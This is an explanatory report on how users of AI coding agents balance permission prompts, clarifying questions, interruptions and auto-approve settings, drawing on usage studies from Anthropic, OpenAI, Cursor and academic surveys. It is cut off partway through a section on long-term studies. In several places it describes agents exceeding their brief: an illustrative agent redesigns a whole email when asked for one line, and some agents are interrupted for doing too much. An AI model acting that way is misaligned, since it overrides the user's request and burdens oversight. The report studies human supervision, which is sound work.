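# When users of AI agents want to be consulted and when they let the agent work uninterrupted

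## What counts as a check-in, and how can a preference be read from usage data?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can use tools. It completes a task for a person by combining steps such as running commands, editing files, clicking on web pages and searching for sources. The best-known agents, such as Claude Code (made by Anthropic), Codex (made by OpenAI) and Cursor, write software. Others operate a web browser, run errands or compile research reports. Use has grown quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

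An AI agent that stops to ask the user about every step saves them little work, but one that never asks may spend an hour on the wrong thing or delete something important. Researchers have begun to use surveys, experiments and records of real sessions to study whether users prefer to be consulted or to let the agent work uninterrupted. Much of this evidence consists of counts of stops, so we first need to define the different kinds of stop.

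### How an agent works through a task

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the result. An agent told to fix failing tests might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit those files, and run the tests again. It uses the result of each step to help choose the next, rather than following a script. Each use of a tool is one action, or "tool call" in the technical literature. A turn is everything the agent does between a user message and when it stops, and a session is a series of turns.

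A check-in is any point where the agent stops for the user's input. There are three main kinds. With a permission prompt, the agent asks the user to approve one specific action before taking it. With a clarifying question, it asks what the user wants or how to proceed. With a plan approval, the user accepts, edits or rejects the agent's proposed plan before work starts. Users can also step in unasked. An interruption stops the agent while it is working, and pushback is a correction, rejection or failure report that the user sends after the turn has ended.

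The following invented session contains all five. A developer who looks after a small online shop asks an agent to add a discount-code box to the checkout page. The settings require the agent to propose a plan first. After that, it may read and edit files freely, but it must ask before running a command.

The agent reads six files in a minute and proposes a plan that includes a new database table for the codes. The developer removes that step, points to an existing settings file and accepts the rest. Approving the plan takes a couple of minutes of careful reading, but it protects against a long stretch of work in the wrong direction, since a line of a plan is easier to change than finished code.

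Half a minute and two actions later, the agent asks whether the discount applies before or after shipping. The question takes the developer away from other work, and the agent may sit idle until the developer answers. The agent could guess instead, but a wrong guess creates work to fix later. Wu and colleagues describe this same tradeoff. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues use the term "clarification spiral" for when guessing goes badly and the user rejects a result, explains more, and then finds a new misunderstanding.

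After getting the answer, the agent edits three files and requests permission to run the shop's tests. The developer clicks to approve, and the turn ends after another minute and a half of work. A permission prompt takes seconds to answer, but there can be dozens of them, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The prompts protect against individual harmful actions. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code.

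In the second message, the developer asks for the discount to appear on the email receipt. Twenty seconds in, after two file reads and one edit, the agent is redesigning the whole email, so the developer presses Escape. Interrupting saves time and prevents further damage, but the user has to be watching to do it, and watching takes most of the effort.

The third message asks only for one extra line, and the turn takes forty seconds of work. The agent writes the line, gets permission to run the tests, and then asks permission to send a trial email to real customers. The developer refuses. Claude Code can rewind its own file edits but, as Anthropic notes, not actions that affect remote systems, so the email prompt let the developer stop an action that could not be undone.

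Finally, the developer tries the page and reports that expired codes still work, which is pushback. The drawback is that a person had to find the fault, and pushback is the last protection before the shop's customers find it. The agent reads a file, edits it, gets permission to run the tests and finishes in a minute.

### Five roles for the user

The developer had several roles in that short session. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role their design leaves to the user, and illustrates each level with the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

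1. Operator. The user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on demand, for instance by suggesting search terms or summarising a document the user has opened.
2. Collaborator. Both plan and both work. The user edits the agent's plan directly, hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent leads and asks for direction, such as which areas of the literature to explore more deeply. The user can comment and request changes but cannot take the controls.
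4. Approver. The agent contacts the user only when it is blocked or is about to do something consequential. It asks for a password, or for a yes to a report format it has already picked.
5. Observer. The agent delivers the report alone. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

In the shop session, the user acts as a collaborator when editing the plan, a consultant when answering the shipping question, and an approver when clicking through test runs. Feng and colleagues see a danger in the approver's role in particular, because disengaged users may rubber-stamp requests.

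They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its maker requires it to consult the user before each action, so the number of check-ins a person sees depends first on what the company decided. When Wu and colleagues tried the five roles as survey options, pilot participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, and the final questionnaire used a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

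### The measures, computed

Six measures recur in studies of usage data. The table applies them to the shop session, counting only the time the agent was working and treating every check-in as a pause within a turn.

| Measure | How to compute it | Shop session |
|---|---|---|
| Turn duration | Working time per turn, usually given as a median or an extreme percentile | 180, 20, 40 and 60 seconds; median 50 |
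| Actions per prompt | Actions divided by user messages | 20 ÷ 4 = 5 |
| Share of sessions on auto-approve | Sessions set to run without permission prompts, divided by all sessions | 0 of 1 |
| Interruptions per turn | Interrupted turns divided by all turns | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Questions per turn | Turns with a clarifying question divided by all turns | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Approval rate | Permission prompts approved, divided by permission prompts shown | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% |

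*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection of such sessions. It holds about 2 million actions and 229,000 user prompts, or just under nine actions per prompt.

The results depend heavily on where a turn ends, even when the developer does the same things. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) ends a turn when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The shipping question therefore splits the first turn in two, so the session has five turns instead of four and its longest turn shrinks from three minutes to a minute and a half. Baumann and colleagues let a turn continue past a question until the agent gives its response. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as a run of interactions bounded by human input. Read strictly, that would make every answer and every click a boundary, and the session would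 have ten turns averaging thirty seconds.

Studies also define pushback differently. Baumann and colleagues count only messages that follow a finished turn as pushback and count interruptions separately, which gives the shop session one case. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) includes interruptions and refused actions as well, which gives three. Any count of interruptions misses some steering, because a Claude Code user can type a correction without stopping the agent, which reads it within the same turn, as soon as the running actions finish.

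The approval rate is perhaps the easiest to misread. If the developer had ticked "don't ask again" at the first test run, the two later test runs would have gone ahead without a prompt. The rate would still be three out of four across all permission decisions, but one out of two across the prompts a person answered. The raw logs can separate these cases. The "tool decision" entry in Anthropic's logging format has a field for the source of each decision, such as a configuration rule or the user, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar field for Codex. A published approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these sources it counts.

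Auto-approve is a yes-or-no measure, so the shop session scores zero even though 17 of its 20 actions ran without a permission prompt.

### Why a count is not a preference

Even with the definitions fixed, all of these numbers can move while nobody's wishes change.

The average length of a turn can fall because the mix of users changes, even if no individual becomes more cautious. If newcomers let an agent run for one minute at a time and veterans for ten, the average falls from 5.5 minutes to 3.25 when newcomers' share of turns rises from half to three quarters. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and suggests that this broader population may be one reason the longest turns got shorter at about that time.

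Samples of usage data can also be unrepresentative. Every developer in the SWE-chat collection chose to install a logging tool and publish the logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own code repository. Sessions in which the user throws away everything the agent wrote usually never enter the data, so the people most annoyed with their agent may be missing.

How often an agent asks also depends on the task. In Baumann and colleagues' data, agents stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. A developer who reviews code in March and writes it in April would see the rate of questions more than double.

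How long a turn takes also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as quickly as usual. A ten-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take four minutes in that mode, even though the user had handed over the same amount of work.

Users interrupt agents for different reasons, so even this deliberate act is an imperfect signal of how closely they want to be involved. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group (32%), the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the user had already received enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally. A wish for closer control fits the first group reasonably well but hardly fits the two 7% groups.

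### Stated preference, revealed preference and defaults

A stated preference is what people say they want. When Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Such answers have no consequences for the developers, and they depend on how the question is worded. A revealed preference is what people's choices suggest they want. Choices have the advantage of carrying consequences, but they indicate a preference only if the person knew there was a choice and could easily have chosen differently.

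Default settings break that condition, because many people never open the settings page and their behaviour reflects the manufacturer's choice. Claude Code, for example, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August for subscribers who had not set their own default. Under the old default, a session without permission prompts meant that someone had looked for the setting. Now it may mean only that someone opened the program, and manual sessions are more likely to reflect a decision. A chart of auto-approve use that spans the change would show a jump even if no user had come to trust the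 agent more.

Even when users deliberately switch to auto-approve, this shows only that they dislike permission prompts, not that they want to be left alone. The switch doesn't cover the agent's clarifying questions, which no Claude Code mode answers on the user's behalf.

Codex's default approval setting depends on the folder. For folders under version control, where changes are easy to reverse, OpenAI's documentation recommends a preset that lets the agent edit files and run commands in the working folder without asking. It recommends starting in read-only mode elsewhere. A developer whose preferences stay the same will therefore see different numbers of prompts in the two kinds of folder.

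The most troublesome example comes from Cursor, whose *Run modes* lists three settings: Auto-review, in which a classifier checks the riskier actions; Allowlist, in which only actions on the user's own list run without approval; and Run Everything. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, records that Auto-review became the documented default in June 2026. Some users who had picked Allowlist found that their setting kept changing. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* explains that the card asking for approval of a command includes an "Enable Auto-review" box, ticked by default, and that clicking Run with it ticked changes the mode permanently. In a second thread, *Run mode not respected*, a user lists the steps to reproduce this and objects that the box should never be ticked by default. These users had chosen the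 stricter setting, and some repeatedly restored it, but a usage log would show them approving a command and then moving to a setting with fewer prompts, just as it would for users who had come to trust the agent.

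## Are users handing over longer tasks?

Some users are handing over longer tasks. The typical turn with a coding agent still lasts under a minute, but the longest turns have gotten longer. By May 2026, about a quarter of OpenAI's individual Codex users were handing over at least one task a month that would take a person a full working day.

People often mix up three quantities when they claim that users are handing over longer tasks: how long an agent runs before it stops, how long the task would take a person, and how many agents a user runs at once. Suppose a developer hands over a job that would take a person eight hours. One agent might finish it in thirty minutes, while three agents sharing the work might need ten minutes each. Using three agents would cut the run time per agent by two thirds, even though the job is the same.

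### How long agents run

The best-known run-time figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study. They are all based on Claude Code, where the researchers could follow a session from start to finish. The study also sampled about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, but the researchers could not link these into sessions. Privacy rules kept them from reading the transcripts, so Claude did any sorting that depended on content, such as judging how hard a task was.

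The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

A small share of turns can raise the 99.9th percentile without changing the median. If three turns in every thousand became hour-long jobs, the 99.9th percentile would pass an hour. The rise therefore shows that some users were letting Claude Code run for much longer, but not whether a few did so every day or many did so occasionally.

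Two other datasets cover later months. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, collected Claude Code records from its customers in spring 2026. The SWE-chat collection covers January to September 2026 and now holds almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users. The developers' logging tool, Entire, links each session to the code that the developer eventually keeps and records whether a person or the agent wrote each line. Baumann and colleagues timed only the Claude Code turns so that their results could be compared with Anthropic's.

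| Source | Period | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 to January 2026 | about 45 seconds | under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | January to September 2026 | about 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

Most turns are short in all three, but the rows don't form a trend because they cover different populations and measure time differently. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes starting from one, so its median of one minute is the lowest value possible. It also includes time the agent spends waiting. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build to finish, and another that ran a check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

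There is little run-time data from the second half of 2026. In SWE-chat, which runs to September, the median run time stayed flat and the longest turns fluctuated without clearly rising. This is weak evidence of a plateau because the longest 0.1% of turns amount to at most about 230 in the whole collection, so each week's figure depends on a handful of them.

### How large the tasks are

The growth in task size is much clearer than the growth in run time. The main evidence comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and academic economists. It compares individual users on personal plans, organisational users on business plans, and OpenAI's own workers. Weekly active users of Codex grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026.

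Johnston and colleagues measured task size only for individual users, in a random 0.1% sample of the accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. A language model read a subset of the requests and estimated how long each would take an experienced person without AI. The share of active users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The researchers describe this second increase as nearly tenfold since the start of the year; measured from December, it is about twelvefold.

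An "at least one" measure can rise just because people send more requests, which gives them more chances to send a large one. By a rough calculation, if all users were alike and the mix of requests had stayed the same, sending 2.8 times as many requests a month would explain the whole increase at the one-hour mark. The same growth would have raised the eight-hour share to only about 6%, and reaching 25.6% would have taken about fourteen times as many requests. Heavier use could therefore explain the first increase, but probably not most of the second.

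A large request also doesn't mean the user leaves the agent to work alone. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. People hand over the biggest piece first, then send smaller refinements.

SWE-chat, which records who wrote each line of code, classes a session as "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept. These sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Some of the rise may come from new users, since the number of code repositories in the collection more than tripled between April and September. A person can also direct an agent closely without typing any code, and users in vibe coding sessions correct the agent about as often as other users do. The trend therefore shows people delegating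 the writing of code more than the decisions about it.

Evidence from companies comes mostly from Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago who has studied the use of Cursor. Sarkar's first study examined what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way of generating code. According to RDEL's newsletter summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared the change in output at 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with the change at 8 that did not, which removes any trend common to both groups. Weekly merges, meaning changes accepted into the shared code, rose by 39%, and developers did not undo them significantly more often over the next six months. LeadDev reports that developers asked the agent to implement code in nearly two thirds of first messages, and that the rest included requests for explanations and plans.

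These results show more work passing through the agent, but not whether individual tasks got longer, since a merge can be any size. The second study looks more directly at ambition. Sarkar and Cursor followed developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026 to see whether better models led people to do more of the same work or to attempt work that had been out of reach. Two much stronger models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, were released during that period. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Cursor's own account of the project, written by Melas-Kyriazi, reports that better AI led to greater demand for AI.

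Cursor's more recent figures suggest the same trend. The median pull request (a set of changes a developer submits for review) more than doubled in size between the first week of January and November 2026. But a developer can build one large pull request from many small instructions, so larger pull requests don't necessarily mean that users are handing over longer tasks.

### How many agents run at once

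Most Codex users run one agent at a time. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex turns each user had going at once in different threads, ignoring overlaps of 30 seconds or less. In the week before June 11, 2026, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organisational users never had two agents working at the same time. Among those who did, most never went above two. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of workers ran just one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point in the week.

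The same split appears in total daily run time. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on June 11. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours per day, up nearly 88% since April 7. The total can exceed 24 hours because it adds up overlapping turns. Totals were much lower outside the company, where the median user still ran Codex only occasionally. But the 99th percentile there grew by about 25% among organisational users and about 50% among individuals.

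None of this measures how long an agent works before it needs its user. Seventy-one hours could be three agents running around the clock, or 284 fifteen-minute turns with a person reading each result, which would involve a great deal of consultation.

Cursor's figures from late 2026 show a similar gap among its customers. In the most engaged group, 86.6% of users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. The comparison is partly circular, because Cursor ranks users by how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) they use, and running several agents at once uses tokens quickly.

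An agent can also start helpers, called subagents, and did so in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat. Counting a user's open threads would miss these subagents. They also tend to shorten the turn because they share the work.

### Why the numbers rose

Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain why the longest turns have grown. It argues that if capability alone drove run time, the longest turns would have jumped with each new model, but they grew smoothly from October to January. Later evidence weakens this argument. Jellyfish Research did see a jump when people first tried Opus 4.7. The 99.9th percentile of run time had held at around 70 to 100 minutes under Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then spiked above 150 minutes before settling near 90 by late April. The newsletter Latent Space reads Anthropic's own chart as a dip when the number of users doubled, followed by a rebound when Opus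 4.6 came out. Even a smooth rise could come from better models, because people need weeks to find out what a new model can do.

Growing trust is harder to demonstrate. Anthropic's best evidence is from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Employees may have intervened less because they trusted Claude more, or just because they had fewer mistakes to correct. Separating these explanations requires following the same people over time, which population averages don't do.

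New users can push the figures in either direction. Anthropic suggests that newcomers, who grant less freedom, kept the median turn flat while experienced users were delegating more. In Codex, newcomers may have pushed the numbers up. Johnston and colleagues found the fastest growth among people who are not developers, and someone who cannot program may well ask for an entire app in one sentence. By the study's measure, that request is days of skilled work, even though the user is not being especially trusting and could not do the job themselves.

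The kind of work also varies. One of Anthropic's guesses about the decline after mid-January is that people worked on hobby projects over the holidays, then returned to more tightly defined tasks at work. A hobbyist can let an agent run for an hour on a game because nobody depends on it.

Finally, companies change their products and their instructions to staff. The 39% rise in merges in Sarkar's first study followed a change in the default setting rather than a change in developers' preferences. Codex users can save instructions for a recurring job as a "skill", which makes it easier to hand over a long procedure in a single message. The share of active users who invoked a skill each week rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between March 1 and June 11, 2026. At OpenAI, the share of AI output that departments such as legal and recruiting produced on Codex rose from about 20% to 75% within a month, during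 a company-wide push that included training sessions. Claude Code's switch to auto mode in August would also lengthen turns in any dataset that treats each approval click as the end of a turn, even if users kept assigning the same work.

Better models and product changes are better-supported explanations than growing trust, because some of the evidence for them is tied to a release date or a change of default. Many users may have become more trusting, but these population figures can be explained without that.

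### Do users grant less autonomy than models can handle?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It bases this partly on a comparison with measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR gives a model many tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Opus 4.5's time horizon was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

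Time horizons have grown much longer since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error (5.3 to 66 hours). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models are still improving rapidly but that their abilities are getting harder to measure. The gap between a 12-hour horizon and the 55-minute turns in SWE-chat looks like about thirteen to one, up from about seven to one in Anthropic's comparison.

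But a time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, while a turn's length measures how long the agent ran, so comparing them requires knowing how fast the agent works. If an agent worked at a human pace, a 42-minute turn would contain 42 minutes of human work, about a seventh of Opus 4.5's horizon. If it worked fifteen times as fast, the same turn would contain ten and a half hours, twice the horizon, and there would be no overhang. The true speed varies from task to task, and an agent waiting for a build to finish isn't doing any work. Anthropic acknowledges that the measures are not directly comparable, but still takes them together as a sign that practice lags behind capability.

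Users also have good reasons not to hand over a task at the edge of a model's horizon. By definition, the model fails half of such tasks. METR's tests involve no human interaction and no real consequences, and their tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human completion times come from people new to the project, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer. A user who knows the code might finish it much sooner. Users also have reason to stay involved where success is a matter of judgment, because models do worse there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

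The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time (how long horizons take to double) moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

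The Codex data allow a fairer comparison because they also estimate human time. In May 2026, when the best measured horizon had reached about 12 hours, roughly three quarters of individual users sent no request estimated to take a person eight hours or more. So most people requested shorter tasks than the strongest models could complete about half the time. That fits Anthropic's claim, but it doesn't show that users were holding back, because they may not have had any day-long tasks to hand over.

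The best evidence of an overhang is that OpenAI's workers use AI differently from everyone else. Johnston and colleagues point out that if capability alone determined use, people with access to the same model would use it in similar ways, and they don't. Something other than the model is holding outside users back, but it may not be a wish to be consulted. OpenAI's workers have no limits on how much AI they use, and they get training and advice from colleagues who build the product. An individual subscriber who runs one agent at a time may just be trying not to run out of credit.

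## Do users interrupt less as they gain experience with an agent?

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it nearly twice as often per turn as newcomers do, even though they also run about twice the share of their sessions without permission prompts. The heaviest users may have worked differently from the start, so this doesn't show that experience makes people interrupt more. The few studies that follow the same developers for months don't measure interruptions, but one suggests that people check an agent's finished work less as they get used to it.

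### The two curves

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic plotted the behaviour of everyone who had signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025 against the number of sessions on their account. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. The interruption rate may level off among the most experienced users, but there is too little data on them to be sure.

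Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A newcomer who approves each action in advance can refuse a bad one, and so seldom needs to press Escape. A user who has turned the prompts off has to watch the agent and step in instead. Suppose a newcomer refuses four actions and interrupts five times in every 100 turns. Later, on auto-approve, the same person refuses nothing and interrupts nine times. The user stops the agent nine times in both cases, but the number of interruptions rises from five to nine because refusals don't count as interruptions.

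Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may have better instincts about when to intervene. It concludes that a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people instead need to be able to step in.

I put less weight on the rise in interruptions than Anthropic does. An interruption shows only that the user was paying attention at that moment. In the other 91 turns in 100, the user may have been watching and content with the agent's work, or may not have been watching at all.

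### Do the curves follow the same people?

The curve only partly shows how individual users change with experience. Most people who have a tenth session never reach 750, so the experienced end of the curve describes a small and unusual part of the group at the beginning. Nobody in the study could have had an account for more than five months, so reaching 750 sessions took an average of about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unlike the others from the first week.

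Dropouts alone could have raised the auto-approve average. Suppose half of all newcomers never use auto-approve and the other half use it in 40% of their sessions. The average is 20%. If everyone in the first half quits before session 750, the average becomes 40%, roughly the increase Anthropic reports. Anthropic (2026) warns about this problem in its March Economic Index report on how people use the Claude.ai chat product. People who signed up a year ago and then quit don't appear in its data, and those who stayed may be the ones who were getting good results.

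User departures explain the auto-approve curve better than the interruption curve. People who leave because the agent frustrates them probably interrupt it a lot before they go, so their leaving should lower the interruption rate, yet the rate rose. Departures could still produce that rise if, for example, professionals who watch closely stay while casual users who never watch leave, but this explanation requires more specific assumptions.

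Experienced and new users also differ in when they signed up. Anyone with 750 sessions by February had almost certainly joined in the autumn, while users with 10 sessions included the people who doubled Claude Code's user base in early 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, so many early joiners used a weaker model in their first sessions than in their later ones. A better model is a good reason to approve fewer actions by hand, however experienced the user is.

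The most serious rival explanation is that experienced users bring harder tasks, which could lead them to approve fewer actions and interrupt more even if their attitude to the agent stays the same. In Anthropic's Claude Code data, users interrupted more often as tasks got more complex. In its data on agents built by other companies, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that harder tasks may explain some of the rise in interruptions.

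Some evidence suggests that experienced users bring harder work, at least in the chat product. In Anthropic's report on Claude.ai, the education needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year for every year since sign-up. People who had joined at least six months earlier were also about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap shrank to about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and was 4 points when they also accounted for factors such as country and choice of model. The choice of task therefore explained some of the gap, but not most of it. The same comparison for interruptions would show how much of their rise comes from the work and how much from the user.

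That report also found that, in contrast to the auto-approve curve, long-standing chat users were less likely than others to hand Claude a whole task with a single instruction and more likely to go back and forth with it. Experience doesn't seem to lead people to delegate more in every product.

One difference is that, when Anthropic collected these data, every new Claude Code user started with manual approval and could switch it off. Some of the rise in auto-approve must therefore come from people finding a setting they would have picked on the first day. The average would also rise gradually if each user switched just once, some after 20 sessions and others after 400, so the gradual slope need not mean that trust builds up steadily, which is how Anthropic interprets it.

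Users can also reduce prompts without turning on full auto-approve. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. The original curve doesn't account for these rules.

The switch to auto mode as the default in August 2026 could help show why newcomers used to interrupt rarely. If it was because the prompts gave them another way to stop the agent, newcomers who start in auto mode should interrupt in more than 5% of turns from the start, unless the reviewing model blocks most of the actions they would object to. If people need practice to know when to step in, newcomers should still interrupt rarely at first.

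For now, the curves are good evidence that heavy users of Claude Code supervise it differently from newcomers, but they only weakly support the claim that using it caused the difference.

### Interruptions per turn and per action

Even if each user did interrupt a larger share of turns over time, they might be objecting to a smaller share of the agent's actions. Experienced users may give the agent bigger jobs, and more can go wrong in a longer turn. The numbers of actions in this table are invented for illustration, but the rates per 100 turns are Anthropic's.

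| | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 100 turns | 5 | 9 |
| Actions per turn | 5 | 12 |
| Actions in 100 turns | 500 | 1,200 |
| Interruptions per 100 actions | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often per turn as the newcomer, but a quarter less often per action. If the newcomer's turns contain five actions each, the two users would interrupt equally often per action if the experienced user's turns contained nine. With more than nine, the experienced user would interrupt less often per action.

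Turn length seems to affect how often users interrupt. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed Microsoft developers using Cursor's agent. The developers stopped it early in 39% of responses with more than three actions but in only 9% of shorter ones. They were wary of big batches of changes, and one disliked not being able to track what the agent had edited and where. A user who moved from short turns to long ones might interrupt more per turn simply because the turns are longer.

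So to decide whether experienced users are more or less tolerant, we would need to know how many actions a turn contains at each level of experience. The rate per action is closer to how often people object to what the agent does, while the rate per turn is closer to how often they stop a job they handed over. Counting by session can give another answer. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell in late 2025, which could happen even as the rate per turn rose if sessions came to contain fewer turns.

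Interruptions are also a small part of how people correct agents. Baumann and colleagues found that users in SWE-chat interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back after 45.7% of them. Someone who learns to interrupt early might have less to correct afterwards, and a count of interruptions would include the extra interruptions but miss the drop in later corrections. The 4.5% is close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers, which is a little surprising because SWE-chat's users were early adopters of a new logging tool, though they may not have used agents for long.

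### What newcomers did in 2025

Two studies from 2025 looked more closely at developers using an agent for the first time. Both used models that are now far out of date, so their success rates are mostly of historical interest. Their findings about how people watched and corrected the agent are more likely to apply today.

Kumar and colleagues asked 19 developers to work on 33 real issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had contributed to before. Only three had used Cursor. The developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts but stopped it early in 11%. They rejected its code changes about 10% of the time. When the agent got something wrong, they usually let it finish and then asked for a correction. One developer waited for the agent to finish despite thinking it had stopped being helpful and fearing it would break something.

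These newcomers watched nearly everything but interrupted little, which fits poorly with the idea that more interruptions mean more monitoring. However, they probably watched more closely than they would have alone, because they were thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher and had been told to use the AI wherever possible.

When the agent changed code, the three developers who already knew Cursor followed it live just as often as the others and read the edits about as often. But they read its written explanations after only 18% of these responses, compared with 35% for the others. They were also more likely to share their own knowledge of the project with the agent. They seem to have learned what is worth reading, although three developers are far too few to establish this.

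Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used an agent. At the time, Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions. Each student worked on similar tasks for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Correct solutions took an average of 12.5 minutes of the user's time with the agent, half as much as with Copilot.

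Despite this, participants tended to say they would rather keep using Copilot. Just over half found Copilot's output easier to understand. One complained that the agent didn't know when to stop, and another of "just kind of sitting there" while it worked. Better results weren't enough to make participants comfortable handing over the work within 40 minutes. Some of the students may have come to prefer the agent after a month, but the study was too short to show that.

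### Following the same people for months

Most research on supervision has this limitation. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), for example, uses 40-minute sessions to study how developers oversee agents, and recommends observing people for longer.

Surveys can compare light and heavy users, but they have the same selection problem as Anthropic's curves. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), respondents who used agents more intensively tended to trust them more and were more willing to take risks for a bigger payoff. The averages differed clearly, but how intensively a person used agents was a fairly weak predictor of their answers. People who already trusted agents may also have used them more for that reason. Heavy users were no less concerned about relying too much on AI.

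Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Most reported spending less time writing code, and over the six months their work shifted modestly towards checking it. The researchers use the term "supervisory engineering" for directing the AI, evaluating what it produces and fixing its mistakes. The results are self-reported and cover coding assistants of all kinds, so they can't show whether anyone interrupted an agent more or less. They do suggest that supervision took up more of the engineers' attention as they kept using AI.

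*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct answer. The researchers followed 400 people who reviewed pull requests written by AI agents on public GitHub projects over seven months of 2025. Each person had done at least ten such reviews, for a total of 11,429. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, so that unhappy users dropping out partway would not skew the comparison.

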